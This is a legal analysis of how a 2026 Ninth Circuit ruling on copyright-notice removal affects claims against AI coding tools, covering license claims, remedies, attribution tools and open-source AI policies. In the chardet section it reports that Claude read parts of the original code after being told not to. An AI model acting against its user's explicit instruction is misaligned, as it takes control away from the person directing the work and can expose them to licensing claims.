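| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Northern District of California | Generated pictures lack artists' CMI | Judge dismissed the DMCA claims in 2024 | Supports the result for a different reason |
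| 3D artist v. Meta | Federal court in California | CMI removed from art used for training | Judge dismissed it in August 2026 and allowed amendment | Binding on the meaning of "remove" |

### Infringement claims and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The ruling does not affect claims that a company infringed copyright by copying works for training, or that a model's output infringes, because those claims do not depend on whether anyone removed a notice. The music publishers make both claims in their main motion against Anthropic. Anthropic's main defenses are that training is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause Claude to produce lyrics. Miller's opinion does not help either side with those arguments.

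The publishers in *Concord* can also use Anthropic's filters as evidence, although Tigar gave no weight to the existence of GitHub's filter for matching code in *Doe v. GitHub*. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's "guardrails" against repeating lyrics notified it whenever a user's request triggered them. Lee thought this was enough, early in the case, to infer that Anthropic knew about specific infringements by users. Records from a filter meant to reduce infringement can therefore help a plaintiff prove that a company knew about it.

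Two weeks after Miller's ruling, on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit issued one that worries AI companies more. The court, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a judgment for the information company Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a former rival in legal research. Ross had trained an AI search engine on Westlaw headnotes, short summaries of points of law in court opinions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) called the decision the first of its kind by a US appeals court. The article is a reprint from Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns.

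The Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defense. The trial judge had found that Ross's use of the headnotes was not transformative because Ross took them to make it easier to build a competing product. That product found existing court opinions in response to users' questions and did not generate text. The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

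The two rulings don't conflict, because Miller considered whether anyone had removed a copyright notice, while the Third Circuit considered whether a company that had copied protected text had a valid fair use defense. If a company trains a coding model on a rival's proprietary programs to sell a competing product, the rival can't sue under section 1202(b), under Miller's rule, merely because the model's suggestions lack the rival's copyright notice. The rival can still sue for infringement, and after *Ross* the company would have reason to worry about its fair use defense, at least in the Third Circuit.

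*Ross* could strengthen some claims about notices, because deleting a notice before training can conceal infringement if the training is not fair use. The Third Circuit's decision may therefore matter as much as the Ninth Circuit's to authors who want to revive the theory that the programmers forfeited.

### Cropped photographs, reposts and rewritten software

Miller's rule applies outside AI cases too. Section 1202(b) doesn't mention AI, and before language models existed, people mostly used it in disputes over photographs, designs and software. Authors Alliance recently made a similar point about a different copyright doctrine, warning a court in a brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

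Before the decision, CCIA (2025) warned that making and sharing memes, or altering images, may remove CMI and expose people to lawsuits. The ruling only partly protects them. Someone who captions a still from the middle of a film has removed nothing, because the credits were never on that frame, but someone who crops a photographer's watermark off a picture before captioning it has removed CMI from an existing copy. Fair use and the need to prove knowledge protect most people who make memes.

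The ruling leaves some defendants worse off. Someone who crops out a credit can no longer avoid liability just by making other small changes to the picture, which had been enough in *O'Neal v. Sideshow*. Mullin calls the decision a big win for internet users, which is true for people who make new things but not for those who lightly edit someone else's work.

Reposts on social media are usually easier to classify. In *Batra v. PopSugar* (2019), which Lee cited in her order on the lyrics, an influencer accused a lifestyle website of copying Instagram pictures and removing their links. A judge in the Northern District of California let the claim continue. Miller's rule would not have changed that result, because the website allegedly copied existing pictures without their links. When a platform's software strips hidden data from every uploaded picture, the photographer faces the same difficulty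 as the plaintiffs in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*.

The sums in such cases are usually small. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld an award of $3,750 for infringement and $5,000 under the DMCA to a photographer whose news photo BuzzFeed had published credited to someone else.

Of these examples, rewriting another person's software is the closest to Copilot. In its *Doe v. GitHub* brief, Authors Alliance (2025) argued that section 1202(b) covers exact copies and large excerpts but not new adaptations, because making an adaptation doesn't involve removing CMI from a copy of the original. That argument holds for a developer who reads a library's documentation and writes a replacement from scratch, but not for one who copies the file, deletes the header and then renames the variables.

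It is harder to say whether a developer who translates a licensed program line by line into another programming language has removed its copyright notice. The developer arguably has if they paste the whole file into an editor and replace each line, starting with the header, but probably has not if they type the translation into an empty file.

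## What is left of the programmers' case?

The programmers still have two claims for breach of contract, which the appeal did not cover. They say GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI broke open-source licenses, and that GitHub sold its users' code without the right to. Neither claim requires proof that anyone removed a notice, so both can continue despite the Ninth Circuit's ruling. But the claims are worth much less than the programmers once hoped to win, and the companies have strong defenses that Judge Tigar has not yet ruled on.

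### The two agreements

The license claim is against all the companies. In the current complaint, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Second Amended Complaint* (2024), the programmers say the companies accepted the licenses by using licensed code to build Copilot, and accept them again each time Copilot repeats that code. They allege that Copilot then breaks the terms requiring credit to the owner, a copyright notice and the license text. The claim concerns six licenses: the MIT License, the 3-Clause BSD License, the Apache License 2.0, versions 2 and 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), and the GNU Affero General Public License.

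The programmers also allege that the companies should have offered Copilot's own source code. The GNU licenses require people who distribute a modified program to share its source. The Affero license extends this to modified programs that people use over a network, as Copilot's customers do. The MIT, BSD and Apache licenses have no such rule. To win on this point, the programmers would have to show that Copilot is a modified version of their programs, which is much harder than showing that one suggestion copies a function.

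The other claim is only against GitHub. Its terms of service say the permission users give it "does not grant GitHub the right to sell Your Content", and its privacy statement says it does not sell personal data. The programmers argue that GitHub sells their code by charging for Copilot. They also argue that GitHub acted in bad faith by attracting open-source projects to its site and then building a product to compete with them.

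This claim looks weak. The sentence in the terms of service limits what users allow, and GitHub can argue that it isn't a promise. GitHub does make a promise in the privacy statement, but it is about personal data, so the programmers rely on a definition of personal data that included "documents, or other files". By May 2023, GitHub had added the word "code" to the definition. The programmers can say that this made the existing meaning explicit, while GitHub can say that the earlier wording left code out. A judge would also have to decide whether selling subscriptions to a tool that sometimes repeats code counts as selling that code.

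Tigar dismissed an earlier version of the claim in May 2023 because the programmers had not identified any private information at risk. They rewrote it to focus on the sale of code. GitHub did not ask him to dismiss the new version in either of the next two rounds, so he has not ruled on it.

### *Jacobsen v. Katzer* and the two ways to enforce a license

An open-source license permits copying that might otherwise infringe copyright. If someone ignores its terms, the author may be able to sue for infringement, arguing that the person copied without permission, or for breach of contract, arguing that the person agreed to the terms and broke them. Which claim is available depends partly on whether the term is a condition of the permission or a promise.

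Suppose a license reads, "You may copy this program provided that you keep my name on it." Keeping the name is a condition, and anyone who deletes the name has no permission to copy. If the license instead reads, "You may copy this program, and you agree to send me a postcard," someone who sends no postcard has broken a promise but still has permission. The author can sue only for breach of contract, and the damages for a missing postcard would be small.

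The leading US decision on open-source conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that made free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract and refused to order the company to stop.

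The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, disagreed. The license allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Jacobsen could therefore sue for infringement. The court also said that a free license can have economic value, because authors can gain users, improvements and a reputation from it.

OpenAI cited *Jacobsen* to argue that if attribution is a condition, the programmers could sue only for infringement, not for breach of contract. Tigar rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (June 2024). He thought OpenAI was "likely correct" that the terms were conditions, but held that when someone breaks a condition, the author can choose either kind of claim. He relied on two copyright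 treatises and several appeals court decisions.

His answer let the claim proceed but didn't address whether the license terms are promises or only conditions. A contract claim requires a promise, and a person who fails to meet a condition lacks permission but hasn't necessarily broken a promise. A term can be both, and a judge could read the MIT License as a promise to keep the notice in exchange for the right to copy. The programmers will probably have to defend that reading for each of the six licenses.

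### Whether copyright law displaces the license claim

Section 301 of Title 17 overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights as federal copyright. The license claim is a contract claim under state law, so the companies can argue that it protects those same rights and is therefore overridden.

In January 2024, Judge Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the programmers' claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and interference with business relationships. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a claim about copyrightable material survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and he found that these claims lacked one. The companies had not asked him to dismiss the contract claims in that round.

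Tigar's reasoning should still worry the programmers. Like their license claim, their interference claim was about Copilot giving out code without its license, and he thought the interference claim came down to a right to control copying and distribution.

The programmers' best reply is that copyright gives them no general right to be credited, so a promise of credit adds something that copyright lacks. They can also cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while copyright binds everyone. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law displaced a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions.

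Courts have also ruled both ways on whether copyright law displaces contract claims based on open-source licenses. After Jacobsen's case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed his contract claim in 2009 on that ground. But in 2022 a federal judge in California allowed the Software Freedom Conservancy's contract claim against the television maker Vizio to stand, holding that copyright law did not displace it because a duty to share source code goes beyond the rights in the Copyright Act. The Vizio ruling most helps the programmers' demand for Copilot's source code, which is the hardest part of their license claim to prove.

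### Did the companies need the licenses at all?

OpenAI also argued that the complaint did not explain which contracts it had entered, how it had broken them or what harm this caused. Tigar had found in May 2023 that the programmers had identified the license duties clearly enough, and in June 2024 he declined to reconsider. He was ruling on how much detail the complaint needed, and did not decide whether training a model, or generating code with one, triggers those duties.

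The programmers will find it hard to base the claim on training, because their lawyer conceded at a 2023 hearing that training might not breach an attribution term. Output is a more promising basis, because attribution, as Miller described it, also covers modified code.

Fair use could also weaken the contract claim, although it is a defense to infringement and not to breach of contract. Under version 3 of the GPL, nobody has to accept the license just to receive or run a program. If a company's copying is fair use, the company needs no permission and can say that it never accepted the license. The programmers would then need other evidence that it agreed to the terms. Their complaint makes this harder because it alleges both that they licensed the companies to copy the code and that they never licensed the use at issue.

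OpenAI also argues that GitHub is the one selling Copilot. The programmers answered that the two companies run it as a joint venture. Under California law, the members of a joint venture must agree to share profits and losses and must have equal authority over the business. OpenAI said it had no such authority, and pointed out that GitHub alone had introduced the filter for matching code. Tigar let the claim continue because the complaint alleged that Copilot needs Codex to work. That shows GitHub depended on OpenAI, but a supplier doesn't usually control its customer's business, so the programmers will need better evidence later.

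### GitHub's terms of service

GitHub may argue that its users had already agreed to Copilot by accepting its terms of service, which Tigar quoted as background in a May 2023 order partly granting and partly denying motions to dismiss. Under those terms, users keep ownership of their code but let GitHub store it, "parse" it, show it to other users and make incidental copies as needed to provide its service, "including improving the Service over time". The terms also let GitHub "otherwise analyze" the code on its servers.

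Training a model could plausibly count as analyzing code or improving the service. Copilot's output is harder to fit into these words. The terms let other GitHub users reproduce public code "solely on GitHub", but Copilot's customers put its suggestions into their own programs elsewhere. The terms also give permission to GitHub, so OpenAI would have to explain why it can rely on them. The programmers can add that a right to improve a website does not include a right to launch a separate paid product. Tigar has let the license claim continue without accepting this defense.

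### What the programmers could win

When one side breaks a contract, a court normally tries to put the other side where it would have been if the contract had been kept. That position is hard to value in money when the code is free. If Copilot had credited Doe 2, Doe 2 might have gained a few users or a job offer, or nothing.

California's Civil Code allows a token award when a breach causes no real loss, but in *Aguilera v. Pirelli* (2000) the Ninth Circuit said that a contract claim under California law requires actual damage. An author who sells a commercial license alongside the free one can show damage more easily, because the court can start from the commercial license's price. Only Does 1, 2 and 5 can seek damages.

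The programmers tried to avoid the problem by asking for the money the companies had made. Tigar struck out that request in June 2024. He held that California courts generally don't award a defendant's profits when a valid contract defines the parties' rights, and he declined to follow an unpublished Ninth Circuit decision that suggested otherwise. That decision relied on one California case, in which the contract had provided for such a remedy. He also struck out the request for punitive damages, which the programmers had not defended.

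The table compares the contract claims with what section 1202 can offer a successful plaintiff.

| Remedy | Section 1202 | The contract claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sums without proof of loss | $2,500 to $25,000 per violation | None |
| Compensation for proven losses | Yes | Yes |
| The companies' profits | Yes | Tigar struck out the request |
| Attorney's fees | At the judge's discretion | Normally none |
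| An order to change Copilot | Yes | Possible |

It is unclear how much of the money in the middle column the programmers were still pursuing. GitHub and Microsoft pointed out that the programmers had told Tigar that most of their damages depended on the DMCA claim. But in their final complaint, the programmers headed that claim "For Injunctive Relief" and asked for damages only over the licenses and GitHub's policies. This supports OpenAI's account.

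An injunction may be the most valuable remedy left. The programmers want the court to make the companies comply with every license on code used to train Copilot or repeated by it. Their difficulty in proving a loss helps them, because courts usually grant such orders only when money is not an adequate remedy. But an order this broad might be impossible to obey. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GNU licenses, says that nobody can combine code under the Apache License 2.0 with code under only version 2 of the GPL without breaking the GPL's terms. If Copilot as a whole had to satisfy both licenses, the companies could comply only by retraining it. A judge would be more likely to order them to attach notices to suggestions that closely match licensed code.

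The programmers would also need Tigar to certify a class before they could recover damages for anyone else. Contract damages make that harder because each author's loss depends on what Copilot repeated and what credit for it would have been worth.

### The next steps in court

The trial court case has been on hold since Tigar sent the DMCA question to the Ninth Circuit in September 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Certify Order for Interlocutory Appeal* (2024) requires the parties to notify him within ten days of receiving the Ninth Circuit's decision.

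The programmers had until September 30, 14 days after the September 16 decision, to ask the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, unless the court extended the time. If nobody sought rehearing, they have until December 15, 2026, 90 days after the decision, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If someone did, the 90 days start when that process ends. A justice can add up to 60 days, but normally only if the request arrives at least ten days before the deadline.

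The Supreme Court accepts few of the cases it is offered, and this one is not an obvious choice. No other appeals court has disagreed with Miller about what "remove" means, and there are no findings yet about how Copilot works. The programmers wouldn't necessarily lose their chance by waiting, because the Court can review an earlier ruling after the whole case ends.

Tigar may have to decide whether the remaining claims belong in federal court. The programmers based federal jurisdiction on the DMCA claim, which allowed the court to hear the related contract claims too. With the DMCA claim gone, he can keep the contract claims or let the programmers bring them in a California state court. He has reason to keep them, since he has handled the case for years and section 301 raises a federal question. The programmers might also argue that the case belongs in federal court because it is a large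 class action between citizens of different states.

The programmers could ask to add an infringement claim, or to plead properly that the companies removed notices before training. Tigar can refuse if they have waited too long, and they have had since 2022 to make these claims. He also dismissed the DMCA claim with prejudice. To claim infringement, they would usually have to register their code first, but they would avoid the argument that copyright law displaces their claim, and they could then rely on *Jacobsen*.

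## Who owes attribution when an AI tool repeats licensed code, and how can it be given?

Anyone who distributes licensed code owes the credit its license requires, even if the code came from an AI tool. This includes a company that ships a program containing such code, although the company may not know the code has an author. The toolmaker may owe credit too, because it gave the code to the company. The Ninth Circuit's ruling left these duties in place but removed one way of enforcing them.

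### What the licenses require

Four of the most common licenses attach the duty to slightly different acts.

| License | What triggers the duty | What has to accompany the code |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Making copies or "substantial portions" | Copyright notice and license text |
| 3-Clause BSD | Redistributing source code or a compiled program, changed or unchanged | Copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer |
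| Apache 2.0 | Giving others a copy or a derivative work | License text, existing notices, a statement in each changed file, and credits from any NOTICE file |
| GPL, version 3 | Giving others a copy or a modified version | Notices, license text and source code, with a modified program under the GPL as a whole |

The MIT License requires its notice in "substantial portions" of the software but doesn't define the phrase. Forty lines could be all of a tiny library or a thousandth of a large program, and in the second case a company could argue that it owes no notice. The BSD and Apache licenses have no such threshold. Miller describes attribution as covering derivatives, which fits the Apache License and the GPL better than the MIT License, because the MIT License doesn't mention derivatives.

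The GPL has the most demanding terms. ACT | The App Association's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of ACT* describes it as requiring people who redistribute the code to make their modifications public, but they have to provide the source code only to people who have the program.

Version 3 of the GPL defines modifying a program as copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission. The other licenses work much the same way in practice. If copyright doesn't protect an excerpt, people can copy it without a license, so they owe no credit for it.

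### Code that copyright doesn't protect

US courts often use a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) to separate the protected parts of a program from its methods. The judge breaks the program into levels, from its overall purpose down to individual lines. They then filter out ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or outside constraints, and anything in the public domain, and compare only what is left.

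Copyright would protect nothing in a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the formula determines the code. It might protect some of a 40-line function that reads dates in many formats, since its author chose the order of the checks, how to divide up the work and the wording of the comments.

Short code can still infringe. In Oracle's lawsuit against Google, a jury found that Google had infringed the copyright in rangeCheck, a nine-line function that checks whether a range fits inside a list. Judge Alsup said he had written similar code many times, but the Federal Circuit upheld the finding in 2014. The companies had agreed to zero damages for those lines.

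ACT goes too far in the other direction when it cites *Google v. Oracle* to argue that functional elements of software "must be fair use". In that case, the Supreme Court assumed that copyright protected the code and found Google's copying fair after weighing the facts.

Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built their *LiCoEval* test, which was meant to count only matches too close to be a coincidence. They had a model complete functions from its training data and functions it had almost certainly never seen. When the unseen functions were simple, the model sometimes still wrote nearly the same code as the original author. The researchers therefore limited the test to functions with more than ten lines, several possible paths through the code and at least one comment. These criteria aren't a legal standard, but a lawyer deciding whether to pursue a match might look for similar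 features.

### Forty lines in a shipped product

Suppose a programmer named Reyes publishes a 40-line function for reading dates under the MIT License. An AI tool reproduces the function from memory, without the notice, for a developer at a California company. The company then sells an app that includes it. Assume that copyright protects the function and that the 40 lines are a substantial portion of Reyes's software.

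Reyes's claim against the toolmaker under section 1202(b) fails in the Ninth Circuit if the tool predicted the code the way Copilot did in *Doe v. GitHub*. The company hasn't deleted a notice, so Reyes would need evidence that someone else deleted it earlier, for example before training, and that the company distributed the code knowing this. Before the ruling, Reyes could have argued that the tool removed the notice and that the company knew how such tools worked.

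Copyright infringement is Reyes's best claim against the company, and the ruling doesn't affect it. The MIT License let the company copy the function on a condition that it didn't meet, and under *Jacobsen v. Katzer* an author can sue for infringement when such a condition is broken. Reyes doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the license. The company could argue that its developer never saw Reyes's file, but that is a poor defense if the tool learned the function from it.

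The claim may still be worth very little. If Reyes didn't register the function in time, statutory damages are unavailable, and Reyes would have to prove a loss or show how much of the app's profit came from the 40 lines. Even if statutory damages are available, a judge can reduce them to $200 for an infringer who had no reason to know it was infringing. The most likely outcome is a letter asking the company to add the notice, which takes a few minutes.

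The toolmaker also copied the function, but it has more defenses. It can argue that the developer caused the copying by typing the prompt, or that the output was fair use. Reyes may also find it harder to discover what the tool produced for one customer than to find the function in a published app.

A claim for breach of the license is weak against the company, which never saw the license and so can hardly have agreed to it. It would be stronger if the tool had displayed the license and the developer had used the code anyway. The same claim against the toolmaker resembles the contract claim still pending before Judge Tigar.

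| Claim | Against the toolmaker | Against the company | Effect of the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1202(b) | Fails if the tool only predicted the code | Fails unless someone removed a notice and the company knew | Defeats most such claims |
| Copyright infringement | Possible, with disputes over who made the copy and fair use | Strongest claim, but often worth little | None |
| Breach of license | Unsettled | Weak if the company never saw the license | None |

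If Reyes had used the GPL, adding a notice would not be enough, because the license might require the company to offer the whole app's source code. Most companies would replace the function instead. Version 3 of the GPL restores a first-time violator's rights if the violator fixes the problem within 30 days of the owner's complaint, though Reyes could still seek damages for the earlier copying.

The ruling also gives toolmakers an odd incentive to leave out copyright notices, because including them can expose careless customers to a claim. If a tool inserts Reyes's notice above the function and the developer deletes it, the developer has removed a notice from an existing copy, which section 1202(b) forbids. If the tool leaves the notice out, neither the tool nor the developer has removed one from an existing copy.

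### Copilot's filter and code references

GitHub's filter for matching code has a threshold of about 150 characters, or a few lines, not counting spaces and line breaks. Reyes's function would be well over that. A few months after the filter came out, GitHub acknowledged in *Preview* (2022) that blocking doesn't suit every use, and promised to show developers where similar code appeared and under what license.

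Copilot customers can now choose to block suggestions that match public code or to see references to the matching code. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub. If the customer allows matches, Copilot links to the matching files and names any license it finds.

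The documentation also describes several gaps:

- Copilot doesn't search private repositories or code published outside GitHub.
- GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the search can miss new code and code that its owner deleted before the last refresh.
- For suggestions that appear as a developer types, Copilot logs a reference only after the developer accepts one, and it doesn't check suggestions that the developer has altered.

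A model can alter the code too. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that Copilot's filter stopped exact copies but let through copies with small changes. Their test is four years old, but a search for matching text will always have some trouble with rewritten text. This is a serious limit if most of Copilot's copies are inexact, as the programmers alleged.

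A reference also falls short of the attribution that the licenses require. The MIT License requires the copy to include the notice itself, so a link in a log isn't enough. GitHub leaves it to the developer to add the credit or delete the code. This is workable for someone accepting a few lines at a time. But Copilot's cloud agent, which carries out whole tasks on its own, records matches in its session logs, and a developer who asked for a finished feature may never read them.

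Amazon offered a similar reference tracker with CodeWhisperer, a coding assistant that it previewed in 2022 and later merged into Amazon Q Developer. The tracker flagged suggestions that resembled open-source training data and gave the repository and license. An advantage of this design is that it checks suggestions against the code the model learned from. GitHub's index covers current public repositories, which may no longer include a file that was there during training.

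### Indemnities for customers

Toolmakers have also promised to pay if a customer gets sued. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that it would defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, and pay any judgment or settlement. The promise covered only customers who used the built-in filters, and GitHub's terms at the time excluded anyone who had not set the matching filter to "Block".

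That condition worked against attribution, because a customer who allowed matches instead of blocking them, in order to see and credit the authors, would lose GitHub's protection.

Anthropic began offering an indemnity to commercial customers in January 2024. It excluded claims to the extent that they arose from the customer changing the output or combining it with other material. These exclusions matter more for code than for most other output, because developers nearly always edit generated code and put it into a larger program.

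An indemnity determines who pays for a missing notice but doesn't give the author credit. In Reyes's case it would do little even for the company, since adding the notice would cost less than consulting a lawyer. It is more useful against a large claim, such as one over GPL code in a major product, but a promise to pay damages might not cover the cost of rewriting the product.

### Can a tool find the right author?

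The case for attribution is strongest when the tool repeats a long passage exactly. GitHub already searches for such passages and usually has the file, with its notice, on its own servers, so Copilot could in principle copy the notice into the customer's project with the code. For other tools, independent scanners can at least check the output for matches. OpenChain, a Linux Foundation project on license compliance, announced a talk on using one such scanner, SCANOSS, to check model output against open-source code (*How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code*, 2025).

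Skeptics can point to the example in GitHub's *Find matching code*, where Copilot suggests code for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that replaces some numbers with the words "fizz" and "buzz". Copilot finds two matches, one under version 3 of the GPL and one with no license it could identify. Neither author invented FizzBuzz, so crediting either would be misleading. A cautious company might delete the code for fear of the GPL, although copyright probably doesn't protect it.

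Sorting matches by date helps only a little, since the earliest copy on GitHub may be a copy of something older. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI coding research, calls handling near-identical code under different licenses an open problem. It adds that automated license detectors sometimes reject code that a developer could use and accept code that they should exclude.

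*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico et al., 2025) tested how well a tool can find sources without access to the training data. Its Copilot extension asks a language model to search the web for pages related to a piece of generated code, then compares the code on those pages with the generated code and looks for a license. Across 201 programming tasks, the search returned 541 links, but the researchers judged only 43 of them highly relevant. The extension found a license for 240 links, and 223 of those licenses (93%) were correct.

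The extension identified licenses fairly well when it had a page to read, but it seldom had one with code similar to the generated code. This is partly a sign that the code was new, because a function the model didn't copy has no source to find. Few links had at least 80% cloned code, but all of those were relevant.

Asking the model itself for the license works less well. Xu and colleagues did this whenever one of the 14 models they tested produced a function strikingly similar to an existing one. GPT-4o named the right license for 74% of its 47 matches, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 69% of its 84, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for none of its 37.

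The higher scores are weak evidence that a model can identify the source of code, because 62% of the functions in the test were under Apache 2.0. A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would have been right for 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the test, and GPT-4o was right for 85% of those it repeated. Copyleft licenses are a better check, and the 14 models together named the right license for only 2 of 25 copyleft functions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

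Xu and colleagues suggest placing the license after the code during training, so that the model learns to predict the license from the code. This might improve the model's predictions, but a search index is a safer basis for a legal notice.

Some developers try to train only on permissively licensed code. The BigCode project's dataset The Stack kept 6.4 terabytes of such code out of more than 102 terabytes. This reduces the risk that a customer will unknowingly ship GPL code, but it doesn't remove the duty to give credit, since the MIT, BSD and Apache licenses all require it. Xu and colleagues still found copyleft code in a training set drawn from The Stack, often because a file had a different license from its repository.

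Toolmakers can therefore reasonably provide attribution for long, exact matches to public code that point to one license, and could automate more of it. They have no reliable way to attribute code that a model has reworked. This gap matters less in law because much reworked code keeps only the underlying method, which copyright doesn't protect. The hard cases are close adaptations that rename the variables but keep the author's original choices.

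### Open-source projects' rules on AI contributions

Open-source maintainers also have to decide whether to accept AI-written code. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found 118 policies on AI contributions. Of these, 78% allowed AI help and 22% explicitly discouraged it. About half required contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% required a person to take part in the process.

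A larger study gave a similar figure for disclosure. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), Hora and Robbes examined 2,000 repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organizations and found 281 policies. Of these, 48.8% required disclosure, but the projects had not settled on a common way to do it. Both studies imply that most popular projects have no written policy.

Copyright is one reason for the rules, but usually not the main one. In *Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), which covers about 70 organizations, RedMonk found that most policies give more weight to code quality and the burden on reviewers than to copyright. Those reviewers are often volunteers who face many poor submissions. Projects with bans include the Linux distribution Gentoo, the image editor GIMP and the code-hosting software Forgejo.

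Some bans on AI-generated code are aimed at copyright. Gentoo's council banned AI contributions in 2024, citing copyright risk as well as quality and ethics. The operating system NetBSD classes AI-generated code as "tainted". Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes this as an outright ban, but It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* says NetBSD's core developers can approve such code in writing.

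The Linux kernel took the opposite approach in 2026, allowing AI tools and holding the person who submits the code responsible for it. GCC, a widely used compiler, chose a rule between the two. It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* reports that GCC's maintainers reject AI-written contributions large enough to be "legally significant" but can accept smaller ones and tests of any size. The GNU project, which includes GCC, has long advised maintainers that a change of fewer than about 15 lines is usually too small to matter for copyright.

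Both GCC and the Linux kernel ask contributors to mark AI-assisted work with an "Assisted-by:" tag. The tag names the tool, but it can't name a programmer whose code the tool repeated, because the contributor normally doesn't know who that is. If an author complains, reviewers can use the tag to decide which code to check first.

### The chardet rewrite

In March 2026, a dispute over chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, raised the question of whether someone can use AI to replace a license altogether. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft license for libraries, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Blanchard had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the library in five days, kept its name, and published the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT License.

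Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license, even after a complete rewrite, because they had "ample exposure" to the original code (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the old program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code builds the new program from that specification.

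In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard concedes that the process only approximated this. Claude had learned the old code in training, and it read some of that code during the project even though Blanchard had told it not to. It read the largest file after writing the new detection engine, and records attribute 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard.

Blanchard's main defense is that the resulting code differs from the old code. JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names, found a maximum similarity of 1.3% between versions 6 and 7, in three short matches such as import statements. Blanchard also reports that no line in the new version traces back to Pilgrim, but this adds little, because a line that Claude had reworded would also count as new.

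Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether a low similarity score shows that code was written independently. They asked coding agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects, leaving the original code in the agents' workspace. Of 54 ground-up rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity on JPlag and six scored below 5%. Of the 42, 34 also passed tests comparing their behavior with the original's. Scores often varied widely when the same agent repeated a rewrite with the same instructions. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, the three attempts fell on both sides of 25%.

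A low JPlag score is therefore weak evidence that the new program's author worked independently. It is better evidence that little of the original wording survived, which matters more for infringement because US copyright law lets people read a program and write a different one. But JPlag compares sequences of code, and a judge applying *Altai* would also look at the program's structure. Corbet similarly argues that a translation of chardet into Lisp, another programming language, would look very different from the original, yet most people would say it was derived from it.

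Blanchard argues that the two versions are structured differently, since the old one ran many detectors in parallel and the new one passes text through a sequence of stages. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use that license. He commented that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material that survived in the new version (quoted in Willison, 2026). The blog post *You never actually own a project* supports Pilgrim. Fontana's position is stronger on infringement, because an author who claims that a new program is derivative normally has to show what was copied. No court has ruled on the dispute.

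An author would find it even harder to discover a rewrite published under a different name. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had agents describe existing projects' behavior and then rebuild the projects from those descriptions, without seeing the original code. The best detector that worked on the whole test scored a related pair of programs higher than an unrelated pair 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it ranked 20 candidate sources, the right one came first in 22% of cases. In only 1% of cases was the source both ranked first and more similar to the rewrite than to independently written programs.

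Section 1202(b) would probably not help Pilgrim, or an author in a similar position, if the agent wrote new files without copying the old ones. Because it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-written code, Blanchard later replaced the MIT License with 0BSD, which lets people copy the code without naming anyone.
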